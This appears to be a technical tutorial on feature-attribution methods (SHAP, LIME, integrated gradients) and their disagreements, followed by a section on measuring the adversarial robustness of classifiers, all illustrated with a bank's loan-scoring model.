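Readers can also misinterpret the units of an attribution. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, TreeExplainer explains the log-odds by default, not the probability. An attribution of −1 in log-odds lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.27, but lowers 0.95 only to 0.87. TreeExplainer can explain probabilities instead, but only with the marginal method.

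### LIME

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It works in four steps:

1. Create altered copies of the applicant's record. Patel used 5,000 per explanation.
2. Run the original model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the real record.
4. Fit a linear model to the results and report its coefficients.

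In the fourth step, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the copies z, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity that keeps the explanation short.

A common formula for the weight is π(z) = exp(−d²/w²), where d is the distance and w the kernel width, which determines how far the neighbourhood extends. Suppose the loan model gives low scores to people who have never borrowed, and an applicant who owes $10,000 wants to know how her debts affect her score. With everything else unchanged, the model's scores are:

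| Debt | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

With a kernel width of $3,000, a linear fit to these five points has a slope of −0.004 per $1,000, so debt appears to lower her score. With a width of $20,000, the low score for people without debts makes the slope positive, at +0.007. The wide fit describes the model badly near the applicant, but the bank can't tell this from a report that lists only coefficients. It can ask for the linear model's local R², which measures how well the linear model fits the weighted copies, and rerun the explanation with other widths.

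The meaning of a LIME coefficient depends on another setting. By default, according to Patel, the library divides each numerical feature into quartiles, and the coefficient refers to being inside the applicant's quartile rather than outside it. With this setting off, the coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the feature. Neither kind of coefficient is a share of the difference between 0.50 and 0.64, and LIME's coefficients need not add up to it. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression would produce Shapley values if it used KernelSHAP's weights and no complexity penalty, but LIME's own weights are heuristic.

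### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, Captum offers integrated gradients. A gradient tells how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages it along a straight line from a baseline record x′ to the actual record x:

attribution to feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's record. In practice the software averages the gradient at a series of points along the line. The attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′), and a noticeable discrepancy means the software needs more points.

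The gradient at the applicant's own record can miss a feature that contributed to the score. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income up to $50,000 and then stays flat. For someone earning $80,000, the gradient is zero. Averaging the slope from a baseline of $0 up to $80,000 captures income's contribution. The slope is 0.01 for the first five eighths of that range and zero after that, so the average is 0.00625 per $1,000 and the attribution is 0.00625 × 80 = 0.50.

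The attribution depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of $40,000, the same income gets 0.10, and with $60,000 it gets zero. A feature that equals its baseline always gets zero, so if the baseline is all zeros, an applicant's lack of debt gets an attribution of zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the average record and random training records as common alternatives to zeros, and recommend stating the baseline in every report.

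On the copied-feature example with a baseline of 0.5 for both features, integrated gradients gives 0.5 and 0, like the marginal Shapley values. But the two methods can differ when features interact. For a model that outputs x₁² × x₂, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0 for each, integrated gradients assigns two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂. Shapley values with the same baseline assign one half to each, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from 0 to 1.

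Integrated gradients can't explain a model made of decision trees, because the model's output jumps at each split and is flat everywhere else. The gradient is therefore zero at almost every point, and so is the average gradient that the method computes.

### From one applicant to a global ranking

The usual method for ranking features across the whole model computes SHAP values for many people and averages their absolute values. If the signs were kept, opposite effects would cancel, so a feature that adds 0.10 for half the applicants and subtracts 0.10 for the rest would average zero.

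Dropping the signs of the attributions hides the direction of each feature's effect. A high rank for time in the job doesn't show whether long tenure raises or lowers the score. Averaging also hides rare but large effects. If a past bankruptcy lowers the score by 0.50 for 1% of applicants and has no effect on the others, the average size of its attributions is 0.005. A feature that changes everyone's score by 0.02 ranks higher, although the bankruptcy probably decided the outcome for that 1%.

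*Explainable AI for Trees* analyzes a model that predicts mortality from the records of 14,407 Americans. Several medical test results had small average effects but greatly increased the predicted risk for a few people. The paper recommends a summary plot with one dot per person for each feature, which shows the direction and spread of the effects as well as their average size.

Interactions disappear even earlier, in the attribution for a single person. In the three-feature loan example, debts alone lower the score by 0.09, a short time in the job lowers it by 0.04, and the combination costs a further 0.04. The Shapley value splits this last amount equally, which is how debts come to −0.11 and the job to −0.06. SHAP can report the parts separately for tree models:

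| | Debts | Job | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Job | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |

The values in each row add up to the feature's ordinary attribution. In the mortality model, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. A global ranking would show that blood pressure matters, but not that its effect varies with age.

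### Claims that an attribution does not support

An attribution does not show what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. The marginal method changes one input and leaves the rest alone, but a new job may raise her income, reset her time in the job and help her pay off debts. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that includes these indirect effects and separates them from a feature's direct effect on the prediction. To use it, the bank would have to specify which features influence which others, and the attributions would be only as accurate as those assumptions.

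The attribution also doesn't show the applicant what to change. Adding back the 0.11 for her debts gives 0.61, but the value function gives an average of 0.63 for someone with her job and income and other applicants' debts. Running the model on her record with lower debts gives her a better answer, provided that paying them off wouldn't change her other features.

An attribution also can't show that the decision was right, because none of the formulas above uses the true label. If the model refuses someone who would have repaid, the attributions add up just as they would for a correct decision. If the bank's records wrongly count parental leave as a break in employment, the −0.06 for a short time in the job still correctly describes how the model used a false input.

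## Judging attributions that disagree

The bank can explain the same refusal twice and get two different main reasons. It may have used two attribution methods on one model, or run the same method twice with different random samples. It may also have trained a second model, about as accurate as the first, that refuses the same applicant on different grounds. More computing time reduces only the disagreement caused by random sampling.

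### Two methods, one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of conflicting attributions in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all said that the raw values weren't comparable between methods, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

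Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose SHAP lists an applicant's debts (−), job (−) and income (+), in that order, and another method lists debts (−), income (−) and job (−):

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-three lists | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 1/3 |
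| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | The two orderings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

Depending on the measure, a team could report that these two explanations agree completely or that they agree on one feature in three, so readers learn little from a claim of agreement unless the team names the measure.

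The experiments compared LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler gradient methods on reoffending records, German credit records, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which has 20 features, compared with seven in the reoffending data. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

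Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%. They often said they chose a method because of its theory or publication date (33%) or because its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Intuition is a poor guide here, because one reason to explain a model is to find out when it does something unexpected.

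The paper reports that 86% of practitioners had no principled way to resolve disagreements between explanations, but this figure is based on only 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven used a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

Sarpong and Commey argue that many of these methods compute different quantities, so nobody should expect them to agree. This can be seen without sampling error in the earlier linear loan model, which subtracts 0.01 from the score for every $1,000 of debt. Suppose the model also adds 0.003 for every $1,000 of income. The applicant owes $21,000 and earns $80,000, while the average applicant owes $10,000 and earns $70,000.

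| Method | Debts | Income | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, per $1,000 | −0.01 | +0.003 | Debts |
| Gradient × input | −0.21 | +0.24 | Income |
| Marginal Shapley value | −0.11 | +0.03 | Debts |

All the numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient is the effect of one more thousand dollars, gradient × input compares the applicant with someone who has no debts and no income, and the Shapley value compares her with the average applicant. The signs can also differ, because the Shapley value for debts is positive for anyone who owes less than average, while the gradient stays at −0.01.

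Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data fit this account. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Both methods estimate slopes. Gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, and both of these multiply slopes by a distance from a baseline. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement. The investigator checks that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability, and use the same features, and compares their value functions and baselines. The investigator then estimates each method's approximation error by rerunning it with much more computation. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these steps. Few will, since two exact Shapley calculations with the same value function and background data must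 give the same answer. The protocol is therefore mainly a way to find out which setting caused the disagreement.

A toolkit doesn't choose the right setting. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that an explanation's purpose and use have to determine what is being claimed about the model, because the explanation alone does not.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more. Users then see fewer conflicting explanations, but because the developers trained for this agreement, it isn't independent evidence that the explanations are right.

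### Repeated runs of one method

Patel measured how much SHAP and LIME vary when only the random seed changes. He trained one random forest to predict income from census records, then explained its predictions for the same 120 people several times. LIME's value for age, as a share of the total attribution, moved about five times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's. The typical rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. KernelSHAP used about 60,000 model evaluations per explanation and LIME used 5,000, so this doesn't show that LIME is noisier when both use the same number of evaluations.

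Patel then replaced each age with the midpoint of a range, without changing the forest. The six conditions used three, five or ten ranges, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. In all six, the change in KernelSHAP's attribution to age was 2.4 to 59 times its run-to-run variation. LIME's change exceeded its run-to-run variation in only two. A team that hadn't rerun LIME on unchanged data could have reported the other four changes as effects of the rounding.

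Rounding barely changed the feature rankings. The median rank correlation between explanations before and after rounding was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the typical person kept the same top three features. But SHAP's attribution to age changed by an unusually large amount for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the condition, even though their predicted class stayed the same. If the bank changed how it records age, a letter that named the top three reasons would usually stay the same, but one that quoted the size of age's contribution might change.

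Patel shows that the procedure is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with the rounded age, against background records with rounded ages, so KernelSHAP's changes aren't errors. Shapley values must also add up to the change in the score, so some of SHAP's stronger response follows from its definition.

### Equally accurate models

TreeSHAP gives the same answer every time, so rerunning it can't show how much an explanation depends on the choice of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared the models' SHAP values in pairs for cases where all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of pairs. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% had none in common.

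In the census data, the features with the highest attributions were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex among the top features would flag only the logistic regression, although both models made the same predictions for the 200 people compared.

The study calls these pairs "prediction-equivalent", which is too strong. The five models agreed on only 68% of test cases on average, and two models that both approve an applicant may score her 0.61 and 0.95. Logistic regression was also less accurate, at 79% against 82–83% for the trees. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also found classifiers reaching similar decisions through different features. It points out that such comparisons can count two models as disagreeing just because they use different but highly correlated features, as monthly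 salary and annual income would be.

Attributions for tree and linear models may disagree partly because Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and a linear one. With LIME used for both kinds of model on five datasets, the difference fell from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME's linear approximation, but using the same method for every model could also have contributed.

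The study concludes that the type of model causes the disagreement. Part of its evidence is that two XGBoost models with different seeds had identical attributions, but that test is weak. By default, XGBoost uses every record and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that training the same kind of model with another seed made some SHAP rankings unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. They explain this instability by correlations between features. For example, a lender's data may contain both income and the ratio of debts to income, and a tree model can use either one for much of the same information. A small random difference early in training can determine which one the model relies on.

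Caraker and colleagues prove that with such features no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. Suppose one trained model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete one must put one of the two features first, so a ranking that is both stable and complete is wrong about one of the models. A computer proof checker has verified the result.

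Their remedy is to train M models, average the features' SHAP importances, and report a tie when the average difference between two features is small compared with its variation:

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation / √M), with a tie if Z is below 1.96.

With five models, an average difference of 0.01 between two features and a standard deviation of 0.03, Z is 0.75 and the test treats the features as tied. With 100 models and the same figures, Z is 3.3 and the test ranks one feature above the other. But if the differences are normally distributed, about 37% of the individual models would still rank the two features in the opposite order. A bank that releases one model should therefore report how often the order reverses as well as the test result.

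An attribution averaged over 25 models also describes what such models typically rely on, and the model used to refuse the applicant may rely on different things. The bank could avoid this by deploying the average of all 25 models' scores. Averaging the models' signed Shapley values for an applicant, computed with the same background data, would then give exactly the deployed system's attributions.

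### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even if an attribution is perfectly stable, the applicant may not be able to use it to decide what to do about her debts. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. "Complete" here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the background data, which is not what Caraker means by the word. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

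The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the background data lies outside that neighbourhood. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Most neural networks are this flexible, but linear models aren't.

Under these assumptions, any rule for inferring the model's nearby behaviour from the attribution alone satisfies

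specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where both are worst cases over the possible models. Suppose the bank wants a rule that says whether lower debts would raise the score. If the rule says yes with at least 80% probability for every model where that is true, there is also a model where it is false and the rule says yes with at least 80% probability. A coin weighted to say yes 80% of the time does as well.

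Two models that score applicants only on debt illustrate the proof. The background data contain equal numbers of people who owe nothing and people who owe $40,000. The applicant owes $20,000.

| Debts | $0 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, model A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Score, model B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Both models give her a score of 0.50 against a background average of 0.60, so both attribute −0.10 to her debts. If she paid off $5,000, model A would raise her score and model B would lower it. No rule based only on the −0.10 can distinguish the two models.

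A negative attribution therefore doesn't imply that reducing the feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes small models for which the right answer is known. In one, the first feature alone determines whether the prediction stays the same, yet its SHAP score is 0 and the second feature's is 1/2.

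The theorem shows that any such rule fails on some model, but the bank's model may not be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on eight real datasets. They checked whether attributions could predict which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

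These experiments did not include tree models, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, because a tree's output changes in steps and can't form sloping lines. The underlying problem still applies to trees, since one with five leaves could reproduce either row of scores in the table.

Later papers sometimes misdescribe the result. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties. Sarpong and Commey take it to show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but it concerns what a user can infer from any one complete and linear method.

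Several things remain possible. For a linear model, the attributions recover the effect of a change. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient does too. For larger changes, the bank can run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

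where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. If the bank cares about effects of 0.01 within $10,000 of the applicant's debts, and the score changes by at most 0.02 per $1,000, then 22 queries give about a 90% chance. The cost grows quickly when several features change together. One of their examples, with ten features, needs roughly 20,000 queries.

For a single feature in a tree model, the bank can do better than random queries. With the other features fixed, the score changes only at the values where the trees split on that feature. One query between each pair of neighbouring split values, plus one below the lowest and one above the highest, therefore finds every score the feature can produce.

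### Sanity checks and tests with people

Researchers have also looked for tests that a bad attribution method would fail. Sarpong and Commey summarise two that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. In one, the tester replaces a neural network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputes the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they can't be explaining what the network learned. In the other, the tester trains a model on shuffled labels and checks that its attributions differ from those of the model trained on the original labels.

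Guided backpropagation, which filters gradients to highlight important pixels, failed both tests, while plain gradients and integrated gradients passed. Sarpong and Commey list no results for SHAP or LIME. Passing would prove little for SHAP, because its attributions must add up to the score and will usually change when the score does. The shuffled-label test is still an easy way for the bank to catch mistakes such as running the explanation on an old model file.

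A harder test removes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark of this kind in which many popular methods did no better than random rankings. It also cites a chest X-ray study in which seven methods for highlighting the important parts of an image all performed significantly worse than radiologists. The X-ray result is harder to interpret because a highlighted area can be medically wrong and still accurately show which part of the image the model used.

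There is little evidence that attributions help people find a model's faults. Krishna and colleagues cite one study in which data scientists could not use interpretability tools effectively for debugging, and another in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes. The second study concerned the models' design, not attributions.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool that displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME attributions alongside rules taken from the model. Three specialists found it useful for identifying influential features and for avoiding too much trust in predictions. Of the three, the one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble linking the rules to the attributions. The evaluation did not test whether people found more faults when they used the tool.

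The bank could run that test itself by planting a known fault in a copy of the model, such as a penalty for parental leave, and giving loan officers refusals to review. If officers who see attributions find the fault no more often than officers who don't, the bank has no grounds for claiming that attributions make human review safer.

### A procedure for the loan model

The bank can combine these checks into one routine before it relies on attributions in refusal letters.

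1. **Fix the specification.** Record the output, features, value function and background data. For a refusal letter, this could mean marginal Shapley values for the probability of repayment, with a fixed sample of approved applicants as the background. Strongly correlated features can share one attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this with a proof that attributions to single features can fail even for simple functions of correlated features, and a positive result for groups.
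2. **Repeat the calculation.** Use at least ten new seeds, then ten newly drawn background samples from the same population. Keep the two sets of results apart, because more computing time reduces only the variation between seeds.
3. **Test a known answer.** Run the same code on a model simple enough to check by hand. The linear loan model, for example, should attribute −0.15 to the applicant's debts when the background is approved applicants. A feature that the model ignores should get zero, even if it is correlated with debts.
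4. **Retrain the model.** Use new seeds and resampled training records, and count how often the main reasons change. Include other types of model if the bank considered them.
5. **Query the model.** Check any advice about debts or income by changing the applicant's record and running the deployed model again.

For the fourth step, Thackshanaramana offers a reliability score, the average rank correlation between all pairs of models for one applicant. When the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. These cut-offs come from the study's datasets and may not hold for the bank's.

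Whoever controls a model can make its attributions look harmless, so a bank that buys one should also test the model's decisions directly.

The bank should report only the findings that stayed the same. Suppose debts ranked first for an applicant in all ten runs with new seeds, in all ten with new background samples and in 13 of 20 retrained models. Job and income swapped places in half the runs. The bank can then tell her that debts were the main reason its model scored her below approved applicants, and list job and income without ranking them. It can't tell her that debts would be the main reason under any accurate model, because they did not rank first in seven of the 20 retrained models.

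## Measuring adversarial robustness

So far the bank has tested its model on applications as people submitted them. The result of a robustness test depends on which alterations it allows, so the bank has to define the threat model before it runs an attack.

### The threat model

| Part | Common choices | An applicant who overstates her income |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Everything about the model (white-box), or only its outputs (black-box) | The decisions on a few applications |
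| Inputs | All features, or a named list | Income |
| Size of change | A perturbation budget ε under some norm | Up to 5% |
| Goal | Any wrong answer, or one particular answer | Approval |

Most standard tests assume an attacker who knows everything about the model. This is cautious, because a model that withstands every permitted change to its input also withstands any of those changes that an applicant finds by guessing.

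A norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. For a case x, the test permits every valid input z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε.

The choice of norm affects which changes a robustness test covers. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every number to change by up to 0.031. Changing them all by that much gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But the ℓ2 budget allows a single number to change by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so neither test covers the other. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated testing, runs attacks under all three norms, on the grounds that a score under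 one can hide failures under another.

### A linear model with a known answer

Suppose a small model computes a risk score from three features, each measured in standard deviations from its average:

score = 2 × debts − 1 × income + 0.5 × recent credit applications + a constant.

The model refuses any applicant who scores above 0. It correctly refuses an applicant who scores 0.6, so her margin, the distance between her score and the threshold, is 0.6.

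Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most damaging change lowers her debts by ε, raises her income by ε and lowers her recent applications by ε. The score falls by (2 + 1 + 0.5) × ε, so the decision flips once ε exceeds 0.6/3.5 = 0.171. Under the ℓ2 norm, the most damaging change is proportional to the weights and lowers the score by √(2² + 1² + 0.5²) × ε = 2.29ε, so the decision flips once ε exceeds 0.6/2.29 = 0.262. Under the ℓ1 norm, an attacker would change only debts, which have the largest weight, and would need to lower them by more than 0.6/2 = 0.3.

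The same calculation gives the model's accuracy under attack. Suppose the model misclassifies one of five test applicants, and its margins on the other four are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.6. Dividing each margin by 3.5 gives the ℓ∞ change needed to flip that decision: 0.057, 0.171, 0.286 and 0.457.

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

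Readers can infer little about the other columns of this table from a report that gives only one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends looking at the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. A fixed-budget attack looks for an error within one value of ε, so it gives one point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to each case that flips the model's prediction, which gives the whole curve in one run.

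Some papers report the attack success rate instead. Cinà and colleagues include cases that the model got wrong before the attack, which makes the rate 60% at ε = 0.2. Of the four cases that the model got right before the attack, the attack turned two wrong, so a rate based only on those cases is 50%. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) divide robust accuracy by accuracy on unaltered inputs, which also gives 50% here. A model can do well on this ratio while getting many ordinary cases wrong, so readers need both accuracies.

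### Attacks that follow the gradient

For most models nobody can calculate the most damaging change directly, and an attack has to search for it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss L, a measure of how wrong the model's output is for the true label y, and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y)).

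*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and showed that it is exact for logistic regression, whose score is linear. The paper's logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised it to 99%.

Small changes do so much damage because their effects add up. If a linear model has n features and an average absolute weight of m, the attack moves the score by ε × m × n. With 1,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1, the score moves by 1, though no feature changes by more than 0.1. Random changes mostly cancel out. In the three-feature example, random noise within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 flips the applicant's decision only about once in 384 tries, while FGSM flips it every time.

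Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing how networks respond as the input moves along a line, and found them less linear in the direction used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) than in random directions. A single large FGSM step can therefore miss errors that smaller steps would find.

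Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back into the permitted set if a step has left it. For the ℓ∞ norm, Π keeps each feature within ε of its original value. Testers usually start PGD from several random points within the budget and count a case as broken if any run succeeds.

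In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients. Their experiment shows that PGD gave consistent results on the networks they tested but, as they acknowledge, it can't rule out an input with a much higher loss that all the runs missed.

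The linear example provides a simple check on any attack software. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the worst change lowers the applicant's score by 0.7, from 0.6 to −0.1, so an adversarial input exists. If an attack fails to find one, its code or settings are wrong. PGD with ten steps of 0.01, for instance, can move each feature by only 0.1, which lowers the score to 0.25 and leaves the refusal in place. A working attack should fail at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.17 and succeed at 0.18. It should also fail at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, where no adversarial input exists.

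### AutoAttack's four components

PGD leaves the step size, the number of steps and the loss to the user, and poor choices make a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack fixes these choices in advance. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks and counted a case as robust only if all four failed. They also recorded each attack's worst failure, the largest gap in percentage points between a model's robust accuracy under that attack and under the best attack on the same model.

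| Attack | How it searches | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size and the usual training loss (cross-entropy) | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a different loss, run once for each of nine wrong classes | Under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and needs only the model's scores, not its gradients | 70 points |

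APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and halves it when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. The DLR loss divides the gap between the scores of the true class and its closest rival by the spread of the top class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it. Such scaling does affect cross-entropy, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a model is very confident.

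The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy across 43 models was 54.8% under the best version of ordinary PGD and 54.0% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%.

Combining attacks helps even when none of them fails badly, because they succeed on different images. On one model, the best single attack left 29.1% of images correctly classified, and all four together left 26.9%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. They got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the models, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

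### How the libraries organise the tests

In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Foolbox, the user wraps the model in an object that specifies how to query it and which input values are valid. The user then chooses an attack, a norm and one or more budgets. The library returns the altered inputs, and Foolbox also reports which attacks succeeded. The user is responsible for choosing an attack strong enough for the model and checking its implementation, because Cinà and colleagues found ART's version of APGD far weaker than the original.

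RobustBench fixes the datasets, norms, budgets and attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that it normally accepts only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no internal optimisation loop, because AutoAttack's score is less reliable for other models. They also show how much the choice of attack matters, using one CIFAR-10 model and 50 images. Foolbox's PGD left 58% of the images correctly classified, while two of AutoAttack's four components left 52%. The full AutoAttack test gives this model 59.5%, so 50 images are too few for an accurate estimate.

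In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for the ℓ∞ norm and a budget of 8/255 correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of images under attack. A normally trained model scored 94.78% and 0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench's top model for the same norm and budget correctly classified about 43% of images under attack. A figure such as "74% robust" is therefore hard to interpret without its dataset, norm and budget.

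Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a score of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 with the same norm and budget. Their model's internal states start at random, so they had to test it with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. They treat scores from that version as not directly comparable with scores from the standard one, so the result doesn't put their model at the top of the list.

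### Upper and lower bounds

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right under every permitted change, because a stronger attack may succeed where the first one failed. RobustBench lists one model that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to the model's design lowered the score to 73.10%, and it now ranks second. Another model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also tested it on altered images made for the network it was based on.

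Certified methods give a lower bound instead, by proving that no permitted change can flip the model's prediction in a given case. Together, an attack and a certificate can bound worst-case accuracy closely. One CIFAR-10 model on the list has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the true value lies within a 0.4-point range. This precision comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, of which the model classifies only 44.73% correctly. The loss can be much smaller on easier data. Croce and Hein attacked a handwritten-digit model with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and its accuracy under attack was 93.96%.

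Randomised smoothing is a certified method that works with almost any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability of 0.5 to 0 and 0.975 to 1.96.

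In the linear example, noise with σ = 0.25 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.573. About 85% of noisy copies of the refused applicant's record keep a positive score, so R = 0.25 × 1.047 = 0.262, the distance calculated earlier. For a neural network, the software has to estimate p by sampling. If 852 of 1,000 noisy copies got a refusal, a 95% lower confidence limit for p would be about 0.83, and the certified distance would fall to about 0.24. There would also be a 5% risk that this limit was above the true p.

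The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, so the bank would have to deploy the model with the added noise and the voting step. The guarantee also measures changes to the input by Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, a certified distance of 0.5 guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit of 8/255.

### What a budget means for loan records

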